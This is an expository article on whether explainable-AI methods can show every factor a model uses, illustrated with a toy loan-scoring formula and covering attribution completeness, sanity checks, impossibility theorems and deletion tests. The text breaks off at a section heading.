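# Can any explanation method show everything a model takes into account?

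## What it would mean to show everything a model takes into account

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of computer science that tries to describe what a trained model bases its outputs on. Its methods range from shading the important parts of an image to explaining outputs in words. People use them to debug models, look for bias and justify decisions, and in all of these uses an omission can matter as much as an error. For example, a bank could check every factor in an explanation of its loan model and still learn nothing about a factor the explanation leaves out. Whether any method can rule out such omissions depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what "everything" means.

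### Models, activations and explanations

A trained model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers by fitting the function to examples. The input is a list of features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the fields of an application form. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. The last layer gives the output, which may be a score, a label or the next word of a text.

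Anyone who has the weights can see all of this arithmetic, but the amount of it is a problem. ResNet, a widely used network for classifying images, has about 50 million parameters and performs about 10 billion operations on a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018).

An explanation is a simplified description of such a computation. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) gives the usual working definition of an explanation as some information about what influences the model's decision, and adds that one decision nearly always has many different explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, distinguishes the procedure, such as an algorithm, from its result, such as a heatmap. Below, "method" means the procedure and "explanation" means the result.

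### A loan model with four inputs

Suppose a lender's model has four yes/no inputs, each equal to 1 or 0. I is 1 if the applicant's income is sufficient, R if the repayment record is good, P if the address lies in a flagged postcode, and T if the application arrives at night. The model computes a score,

s = 2I + R − 3PT,

and approves the loan when s is at least 2.

The last term is a product, so it is zero unless P and T are both 1. P is 1 in one application in ten and T in one in a thousand, independently, so both are 1 in one application in 10,000. In that case the term subtracts three points. The other terms never add up to more than three, so the model refuses every such applicant, whatever their income and record.

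In this formula, the repayment record changes the score but never the decision. When the clause is inactive, applicants with sufficient income score 2 or 3 and get the loan, while those without it score 0 or 1 and do not. Whether the model "uses" the repayment record therefore depends on whether the output is the score or the decision. Below, "output" means the score unless I specify the decision.

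### Factors, soundness and completeness

A *factor* is anything about the input, or anything the model computes from it, that would change the output for at least some input if it changed. The loan score's factors include all four inputs and the product PT. A *hidden factor* is one that the explanation does not show. PT is also a *dormant factor*, which affects the output only under rare conditions.

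An explanation is *sound* if the model uses everything the explanation shows, and *complete* if the explanation shows everything the model uses. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes the two terms from formal logic and describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". An explanation can easily have one property without the other. "Income and repayment record raise the score" is sound but incomplete. A list of I, R, P, T and the applicant's age is complete but unsound, because the model has no access to age. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives examples closer to practice. Describing a neural network as if it were a decision tree reduces soundness, and showing only 10 of a model's 10,000 features reduces completeness.

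The 2013 experiment varied soundness and completeness separately. The researchers built a music recommender, gave each of 17 people paper explanations of its choices in one of four mixtures of the two, and scored how well each person understood the system. They had expected the middling mixture to do best, but the people with the soundest and most complete sheets took three of the top four scores. With so few participants, the ranking is only suggestive. Even "high completeness" meant only more complete than the other sheets, and was far from everything. The recommender picked songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, and the example sheet from the most detailed condition printed four of them.

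*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but wrong account of how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A feeling that an explanation is complete is no more reliable. Joanna Korman and a co-author, in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, propose that people judge an explanation complete when its causes fit together into a single mental model. An explanation such as "income counts double, repayment record counts once" can therefore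 seem complete even if it omits other factors the model uses.

Agreement with the model's outputs is weak evidence too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes models that predict rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simple substitute model built on race could imitate the predictions fairly well. Anyone who read the substitute as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the original uses race explicitly, and would miss the two inputs it does use.

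Researchers have not settled whether completeness is part of faithfulness. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) divides fidelity, a near-synonym of faithfulness, into completeness and soundness. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), leaving out secondary factors lowers completeness but not fidelity, as long as what remains is true. An explanation of the loan model that omits the PT clause could therefore be unfaithful under the first definition and faithful under the second, so it is clearer to keep the two terms separate.

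### The claim that there is no further factor

To call an explanation complete is to deny that something exists, and denials of that kind need a stated range. Let E be the set of items the explanation shows. Let V be the *vocabulary*, the set of items it is able to name, such as pixels, listed concepts or the features in a learned dictionary. Let X be a set of inputs and ε a tolerance for error. The claim then reads:

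An explanation E shows everything a model takes into account if changing any item in V that is not in E, in any way and for any input in X, moves the output by no more than ε.

Soundness is much easier to prove. It requires only that, for each item in E, there is some input at which changing the item moves the output by more than ε, so one example per item is enough. For instance, the loan model uses T, because switching T from 0 to 1 for an applicant with P = 1 lowers the score by three. A single counterexample refutes completeness, but examples can prove it only if they cover the whole range of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg find the same asymmetry in tests of faithfulness, where a disproof takes a few well-chosen cases and a proof might require the entire input space. The loan model has 16 possible inputs, so anyone can check them all. A form with 100 yes/no fields has about 10^30, and a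 computer testing a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. A proof can sometimes avoid checking each input by reasoning from the model's structure, but it must still hold for all of them.

Each of the three ranges can make the claim trivial. If the vocabulary contains only income and repayment record, an explanation that lists both omits nothing it could have named, but the PT clause stays hidden. At the other extreme, a list of every raw input is complete for any model whose output depends on its input alone, but a list of every pixel in a photograph is useless. For this reason, *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) pairs completeness with minimality, which means including all the relevant factors and no others. Even the list I, R, P, T, which is both complete and minimal among the raw inputs, doesn't show that the postcode counts only at night. The vocabulary has to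 include the product PT to show that.

If internal quantities count as things a model takes into account, the list has no natural end, because any function of the activations could be on it. Researchers who study the insides of networks do not agree on the basic unit. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), they may use "feature" to mean a direction in the space of activations, a node in a circuit, or something else. Learned dictionaries might supply a standard list, but they do not yet provide a reliable inventory of a trained model's features, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

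The set of inputs, X, matters just as much. If X includes only daytime applications, "income and repayment record" becomes a complete explanation of the loan score, with no error. A lender who checks an explanation against last month's files has also restricted X, perhaps without noticing, and the result holds for applications like those.

Whether an explanation falls within a given tolerance depends on how error is measured. If it leaves out the PT clause, it is wrong by three points on one application in 10,000. The average error is only 0.0003 points, which is nearly perfect, but the single error is large enough to get the best possible applicant refused. Small omissions can also add up. Thirty omitted items that each move a score by 0.1 points each fall within a tolerance of 0.1, but together they can move it by three.

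### Is a list of every weight an explanation?

Gilpin and colleagues write that revealing all the operations and parameters of a program such as a neural network always gives "a perfectly complete explanation". Anyone with the full list can recompute the output exactly for any input. But a person could not tell from reading ResNet's 50 million parameters whether the network recognises an animal by its shape or by the field behind it.

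Such a list is complete only as a description of weights and operations. People would ask about things like income, postcode or hour of the day, and they can learn nothing about these from the list until someone translates it, which can leave things out. The loan model's own weights, 2, 1 and −3, need no translation. But if a network with ten thousand weights were trained to compute the same score, the PT clause would be spread across numbers that no loan officer could interpret, even with every weight printed. Gilpin and colleagues accept this point. They ask for descriptions in a vocabulary meaningful to the user, and regard completeness and interpretability as hard to achieve together.

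A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and that merely communicating an algorithm does not achieve this. A detailed description of all the steps is not enough either, according to the judgment as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The court suggested that it could help to state how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the test for a factor given above. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* objects that experts need the underlying formula to derive simpler explanations from it. That is a good argument for disclosing the weights for that purpose, but the weights themselves would still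 not explain the decision to the customer.

Rudin draws a broader conclusion, that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the model, and nobody would then need the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) extends the argument to completeness. The argument works against explanations that try to reproduce a model's outputs in a simpler form, but not against a list of factors. "The score depends on I, R, P and T and on nothing else" is true and complete in its vocabulary, but it does not specify the model, since infinitely many other formulas fit it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation is an approximation and so must deviate from the model on some inputs. Their argument has the same limit, because a short description must lose information about *how* the factors act but need not leave out any factor.

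### One word, several meanings

Researchers who call an explanation complete often don't mean that it shows everything the model takes into account. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research, uses completeness as its example of a property that researchers leave underspecified. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 11% contained any formal definition of their explanatory objectives. They define completeness as coverage of enough of the model's behaviour, evidence or logic for the intended use. Their example is a saliency map, a picture that marks the influential pixels, which correctly highlights a breast lesion the radiologist had already found and contributes nothing to the diagnosis. By that definition,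 an auditor looking for hidden factors needs the strictest kind of completeness, while a programmer chasing one bug may need very little.

Other definitions of completeness differ in kind as well as in degree. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) separates reasoning-completeness, which is how fully the explanation describes the model's internal workings, from output-completeness, which is how well it agrees with the model's predictions. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022), a complete explanation accounts for the probability of every possible label. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), completeness measures how well an explanation carries over to other cases. DFKI, the German AI research centre, describes a test of whether the explanation alone is enough to predict the outcome. An explanation can be complete under one definition and incomplete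 under another. For example, "The score was 2 or more" is enough to predict the loan decision perfectly, but it doesn't name any of the inputs. A bare list of all the inputs, I, R, P and T, would not let a reader predict the decision.

Each of the main families of explanation methods has its own standard for completeness. Attribution methods give every input feature a share of the output, and their designers call them complete when the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. In deletion tests, researchers remove the highlighted features and see whether the prediction changes. A formal proof can establish a sufficient reason, which is a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. Researchers who work with concepts check whether the concept scores are enough to recover the model's predictions. Those who train sparse autoencoders,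 networks that rebuild activations from a learned dictionary of features, report how much of the variation in the activations the rebuilt version reproduces. A circuit is a subset of a model's parts proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour, and it passes if it produces that behaviour without the rest of the model. Researchers test explanations in words by checking whether they mention the consideration that changed the answer. When researchers have deliberately planted a factor in a model, they can count how often a method finds it.

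## Attribution scores that add up to the output

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods, give each feature a score, and the scores provably add up to the exact difference between the model's output and a baseline output. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, calls this property completeness. We call it *additive completeness* here because the scores can have the right total and still leave out a factor that the model uses.

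### Slopes and saliency maps

An early method, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), computes the slope (or gradient) of a class score with respect to each pixel. A large slope means a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Shading each pixel by the size of its slope produces a saliency map.

The loan model's inputs are yes/no, but its formula, s = 2I + R − 3PT, also works for values between 0 and 1, so it has slopes too. They are 2 for income, 1 for the repayment record, −3T for the postcode and −3P for the time of day. For an applicant with sufficient income and a good record who lives in a flagged postcode and applies in the daytime (I = 1, R = 1, P = 1, T = 0), the slopes are 2, 1, 0 and −3. The last one correctly shows that applying at night would lower this person's score by three points. But about nine applications in ten are made in the daytime from unflagged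 postcodes. For these, P and T are both 0, so the slopes for postcode and time of day are also 0 and don't reveal the PT term.

A slope can also be zero for a feature that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although x is the only input. The paper therefore requires that when an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.

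### Integrated Gradients

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, meets this requirement by measuring slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The user first chooses a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any evidence, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, changing all the features together. At each point on the line it takes the slope of the output F with respect to feature i. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

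IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Additive completeness follows from ordinary calculus. Over a tiny step along the line, the output changes by each feature's slope times the distance it moves, summed over all features. Adding up all the steps gives the total change, so the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). An attribution of 2 therefore means two points of the score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Sundararajan and colleagues more modestly call it a check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", which is useful when people use the score as a number, as in setting an insurance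 premium.

### A balanced account of one applicant

For the daytime applicant from the flagged postcode, the baseline is all zeros, which has a score of 0. Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, I, R and P rise from 0 to 1 while T stays at 0. The average slopes are 2 for income, 1 for the record, 0 for the postcode and −1.5 for the time of day. Multiplying each slope by the change in its feature gives attributions of 2, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to the applicant's score of 3.

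This explanation satisfies the axiom but omits two of the model's four inputs. The method computes a non-zero slope for T, then multiplies it by zero because T equals its baseline value. Any feature that equals its baseline gets a score of zero, however much the model would respond to a change in it.

None of this violates the method's axioms. One of them, often called dummy, requires that a feature the model never uses get zero attribution, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. But the axioms don't guarantee the converse, that a feature with zero attribution is unused. Showing that a feature could take any value without changing the decision would require a proof of the kind that establishes a sufficient reason.

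If the same person applies at night, all four inputs are 1 and the score falls to 0. P and T now rise together along the line, each with an average slope of −1.5, so the attributions are 2, 1, −1.5 and −1.5. They now include both hidden inputs but don't show that the two interact. A model with the formula 2I + R − 1.5P − 1.5T would produce the same four numbers for this applicant, but it would take 1.5 points from everyone in the flagged postcode, day or night, whereas the real model takes nothing from them in the daytime. The attributions could also lead a reader to expect that applying in the daytime would recover 1.5 points, when it would recover all three.

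The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose the baseline is a night-time application with the other inputs at zero. Its score is also 0, so it is just as neutral. From this baseline to the daytime applicant, P rises while T falls, and the attributions become 2, 1, −1.5 and +1.5.

| Applicant (I, R, P, T) | Baseline (I, R, P, T) | I | R | P | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
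| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The first two rows describe the same person, model and score. Both are additively complete, but only one shows that the postcode and the hour matter. This is possible because the axiom only requires the attributions to add up to the difference between one output and the output at one baseline, not to include every factor the model uses.

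### SHAP and the efficiency property

SHAP reaches the same kind of total by a different route. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. Starting with none, add the features one at a time and record how much the output changes at each step. Then do the same for every possible order and average the changes for each feature. With n features in the full set N, this gives

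φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In any one order, the changes lead from v of the empty set to v(N), so they must add up to the difference between the two, and so must their averages. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

They also prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. These properties determine how to divide a total among the features, but the resulting scores are not a list of the factors the model takes into account. With the all-zero baseline,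 each loan applicant's Shapley values equal their Integrated Gradients scores.

In practice, SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average over a dataset. The attributions for postcode and time of day are then no longer exactly zero, but they would still look like zero on a bar chart. Because flagged postcodes and night-time applications are so rare, the daytime applicant gets −0.00135 points for the postcode and +0.00165 for the time of day. If half of all applicants have sufficient income, income gets a full point, about 600 times the attribution for time of day.

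Methods with the same total can also divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half, and they call preferring either result "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces such disagreements to choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to use, which path to follow, which nearby inputs to sample and what quantity to pass back through the network. It concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". It also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below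 0.5.

### The 2018 sanity checks

A saliency map cannot show everything a model takes into account unless it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they compared a properly trained network's maps with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which had memorised its training labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images. If a method's maps hardly change in either test, the method cannot be explaining what the network has learned.

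Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no model or training.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its maps of a bird still looked like the bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, even though the correlation between the signed values of the original and randomised maps dropped to zero almost immediately. The multiplication by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) helps to explain this, because it makes the input's shape visible in the map whatever the slopes are. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken a map from a network trained on random labels for a real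 explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods", and later work supports that caution. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when images contained two objects and only one determined the label. The tests have nevertheless become routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them from classifiers to models that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used weight randomisation to check a new kind of saliency map.

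Passing is a minimum requirement and is little evidence that an explanation omits nothing. The loan model has the form aI + bR + cPT, where a, b and c can be any weights. With an all-zero baseline, the Integrated Gradients attributions for the daytime applicant are a, b, 0 and 0. Randomising the weights changes a and b, so the explanation depends on the model and would pass. But the attributions would be the same for every value of c, the weight on the hidden clause.

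### What the impossibility theorem assumes and proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turned such examples into a general result. The result concerns a user who sees only a feature's attribution for one input and wants to infer how the model behaves when that feature changes, such as whether the output responds to the feature at all or whether raising the feature would raise the output.

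The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, it gives each feature the same attribution as it would if that feature's term were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

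The proof has two further premises. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. According to the paper, the proof also works for features with a fair number of distinct values, but it does not cover yes/no inputs like those of the loan model. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it contains models that continue that behaviour elsewhere with simple straight-line pieces. Neural networks built from ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero, easily meet this condition at a reasonable size.

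Under these premises, a user who relies on the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing. Two rates measure success. *Specificity* is the chance of correctly answering "no response" when the output does not respond to the feature, and *sensitivity* is the chance of correctly answering "response" when it does. Each rate is for the worst case among all the models in the class. A coin toss scores 50% on both, and always answering "response" gives 0% specificity and 100% sensitivity, so the rates sum to 100% in either case. According to the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can achieve a higher sum.

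For a model with one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, which doesn't reveal the slope at either point. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One model outputs 0 everywhere. Another falls from 0 to −5 halfway along, then climbs steeply, reaching 0 at the input and continuing to rise beyond it. Both attributions are 0, although the second model is highly sensitive to the feature at the input. A third model outputs −4 at the baseline, climbs to 0 and is flat around the input. Its attribution is 4, although small changes to the feature there don't change the output. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features because each term can be handled separately.

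Bilodeau and colleagues discuss an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem implies that this inference is not valid in general.

The guarantee fails only in the worst case, so the theorem does not imply that half of all attributions mislead. It does not cover linear models, which attributions describe correctly, or model classes too simple to meet the richness condition. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes to one feature. Networks trained in practice might also be better behaved than the worst case.

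The paper reports experiments that looked for signs of this last possibility and mostly did not find them. The experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For a sample of inputs, they varied single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including gradients, did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was near chance. These results suggest that the theorem is relevant to ordinary trained networks as well as contrived functions, though the networks tested were small.

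The paper proposes deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, each random trial has a 40% chance of exposing such a response, so five trials detect it 92% of the time. For ten features at once, such as the pixels of a watermark, the chance per trial is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and the paper estimates that 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

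The loan model shows the same pattern. For the daytime applicant in the flagged postcode, a single query with T switched to 1 reveals the three-point penalty. For someone with P = T = 0, switching either input alone doesn't reveal it, so the tester has to switch both. A form with 100 yes/no fields has 4,950 pairs to try, and none of them would reveal a clause that needed three conditions.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

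People often read attributions as a ranking, with the most important feature first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the order of the attributions in the model at hand, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one, in yet another sense of the word, orders every pair of features without ties.

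The proof is four lines long and has been checked with Lean, a computer proof assistant. Suppose a lender also holds a repayment record from another credit bureau, which nearly always agrees with R. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on R, and another may produce a model that relies mostly on the second record, with almost equal accuracy. A faithful ranking must put R first for one model and the second record first for the other. A stable ranking must use the same order for both models, and a complete ranking cannot rank the two records equally, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

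In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. They propose training many models, averaging the SHAP values and reporting ties between features that the data cannot separate. In tests on synthetic data, the order of correlated features differed between runs 16–19% of the time for single models and 3–4% for averages of 25. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of the least stable pair still flipped in about 30% of cases with 25 models and became stable only with 50.

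This theorem is different from that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, since SHAP has both. The new theorem still allows the features of a single model to be ranked faithfully and without ties. It matters for hidden factors when an explanation shows only the top of the list, as in a refusal letter that gives one main reason, because the random seed may then determine which factor the applicant hears about. Averaging can also mislead an auditor, because a tie between the two repayment records may be a fair summary of 25 models but wrong about the one in use, which might ignore one of the records entirely.

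### Completeness by adding a remainder

Some explanations' scores do not add up to the model's output because the terms they use are too coarse to describe the input exactly. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *GRAIL*, which explains models that classify time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their method divides the signal into regions, such as the spike of a heartbeat, and describes each by a few named features, such as its level, trend and peak. To measure what a feature contributes, the method generates a plausible version of the region without that feature. It divides the credit using a two-level form of Shapley values.

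A signal rebuilt from a few named features only approximates the original, so the model's output on it differs somewhat from the real output. This difference, the residual, is the part of the output that the named features can't account for. GRAIL removes it by adding one more item for each region, containing whatever the named features missed. This item receives an attribution like any other, and the attributions then add up exactly to the output. The reported average remaining gap is 0.000 on all six families of data, and in a worked example on one heartbeat, the automatically generated summary includes the statement "0% of the decision is unexplained".

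The zero doesn't show how much of the credit went to the added items. On FordA, a set of engine sensor recordings, only 18% of the attribution fell on named features under the default settings. The rest went to the remainder, which shows which region mattered but not what about it mattered. A generator that produces rougher signals raised the named share to about half, but it lowered the score on the paper's main faithfulness test, which removes regions and measures the model's response, from 0.864 to 0.790.

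Any explanation can be made to add up to the output by putting whatever is left over into a remainder. For example, an explanation of the loan model could list "income, repayment record and other". For the night-time applicant from the flagged postcode, the attributions are 2, 1 and −3, which add up to the score of 0, and the whole PT clause sits inside "other". The −3 is a clear warning that the explanation leaves something large unnamed. For the daytime applicant, "other" is 0, so it gives no such warning. Publishing the size of the remainder is therefore worthwhile, but a small remainder on the inputs someone has examined is no evidence about other inputs.

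Attribution scores can also add up exactly while omitting inputs the model uses. One of GRAIL's tests concerned a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from an ECG and the patient's age and sex. In the main comparison, GRAIL held age and sex fixed, so the explanations covered only the ECG, and the totals were exact. The totals were also exact on 40 recordings where age and sex could receive attributions too. In that test, age and sex received about a quarter of all the credit, and age ranked above every part of the ECG in 62.5% of cases.

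## Deletion tests and faithfulness benchmarks

Attributions can add up to the output and still omit something the model uses, so researchers also test explanations by experiment. They remove the features listed in an explanation, or remove everything else, then run the model again and measure how much the output changes. These deletion tests work for any explanation that identifies part of the input, but the tester has to decide what "removing" a feature means.

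### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two standard scores come from a benchmark for models that classify text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets, including film reviews and questions about Wikipedia passages, in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. They call such a selection a rationale. A model's own rationale may match the human one without being what the model relied on, so they also compare the probability m that the model gives its predicted label before and after editing the text:

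comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = m(full text) − m(rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, meaning the rationale alone preserves the prediction. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive, 40% confident without the rationale and 85% confident with only the rationale. Comprehensiveness is then 0.5 and sufficiency 0.05. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results.

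Neither score has a natural pass mark, so the benchmark includes random selections for comparison. On film reviews, LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, chose words with a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. On a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 0.437 and 0.081.

DeYoung and colleagues describe comprehensiveness as a check on whether the rationale includes all the features the prediction needed. The formula measures something narrower, and catching even simple omissions requires both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with a good record at either of two credit bureaus, and an explanation names only the first record. Deleting that record changes nothing because the second is still there, so comprehensiveness is zero, which reveals the omission. Sufficiency is perfect because the first record alone secures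 approval. If the model instead requires a good record at both bureaus, deleting the first is enough to lose the approval, so comprehensiveness is perfect. The omission then shows up only in sufficiency, because the first record alone does not secure approval.

### A perfect result that omits the PT clause

The loan model, s = 2I + R − 3PT, gives the daytime applicant from the flagged postcode (I = 1, R = 1, P = 1, T = 0) a score of 3. In this example, the score stands in for the probability, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0. The explanation is "income and repayment record".

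- Without I and R, the score is 0, so comprehensiveness is 3. No other deletion could lower the score further.
- With only I and R, the score is still 3, so sufficiency is 0.

The explanation gets the best possible result on both tests even though it omits the PT clause. Neither test runs the model with P and T both equal to 1, because T is already 0 for this applicant and deleting T leaves it at 0.

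The result of a deletion test also depends on how the tester removes features. If the tester fills in P and T from randomly chosen applications, both are 1 in one draw out of 10,000, and the average sufficiency is 0.0003, which still looks perfect. If the tester sets both to 1, the score drops to 0 and sufficiency becomes 3, which reveals the omission. A deletion test therefore supports a claim only about the inputs and removals someone tried. That claim is weaker than a sufficient reason, which is in turn weaker than completeness.

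### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion also creates strange inputs, such as photographs full of grey holes or reviews with half the words missing. When the output falls, the deletion may have removed important evidence, or the model may be reacting to an input unlike anything in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. Their original network classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

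Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, hold that the first network's collapse does reveal something about that network, since the deletion undoubtedly caused it. They question what the change means. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces each word with a mask symbol. Every importance score now depends on the model's output for that symbol. Because the symbol never appeared in training, the output depends largely on the random starting weights and other training settings. The score therefore partly reflects the random seed, although people read it as a measure of how the model treats evidence.

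Strange inputs also make the tests easy to game. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector that recognises whether a text is whole, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. Whole texts go to the original model. For the edited texts, the program outputs whatever confidence gives the best score. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one method's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the accuracy on whole reviews. Randomly highlighted words reached 0.65, above the best score without the detector, 0.38.

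Even when no one games a deletion test, its results depend on what replaces the deleted parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a model that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted the highest-ranked regions first and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. With black patches, the six methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random ranking scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the methods from the random ranking. When they instead blocked the regions inside the network, the random ranking scored 0.512 and the best methods scored 0.336. Akter (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treats such scores as complementary evidence for this reason.

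### Removing features and retraining

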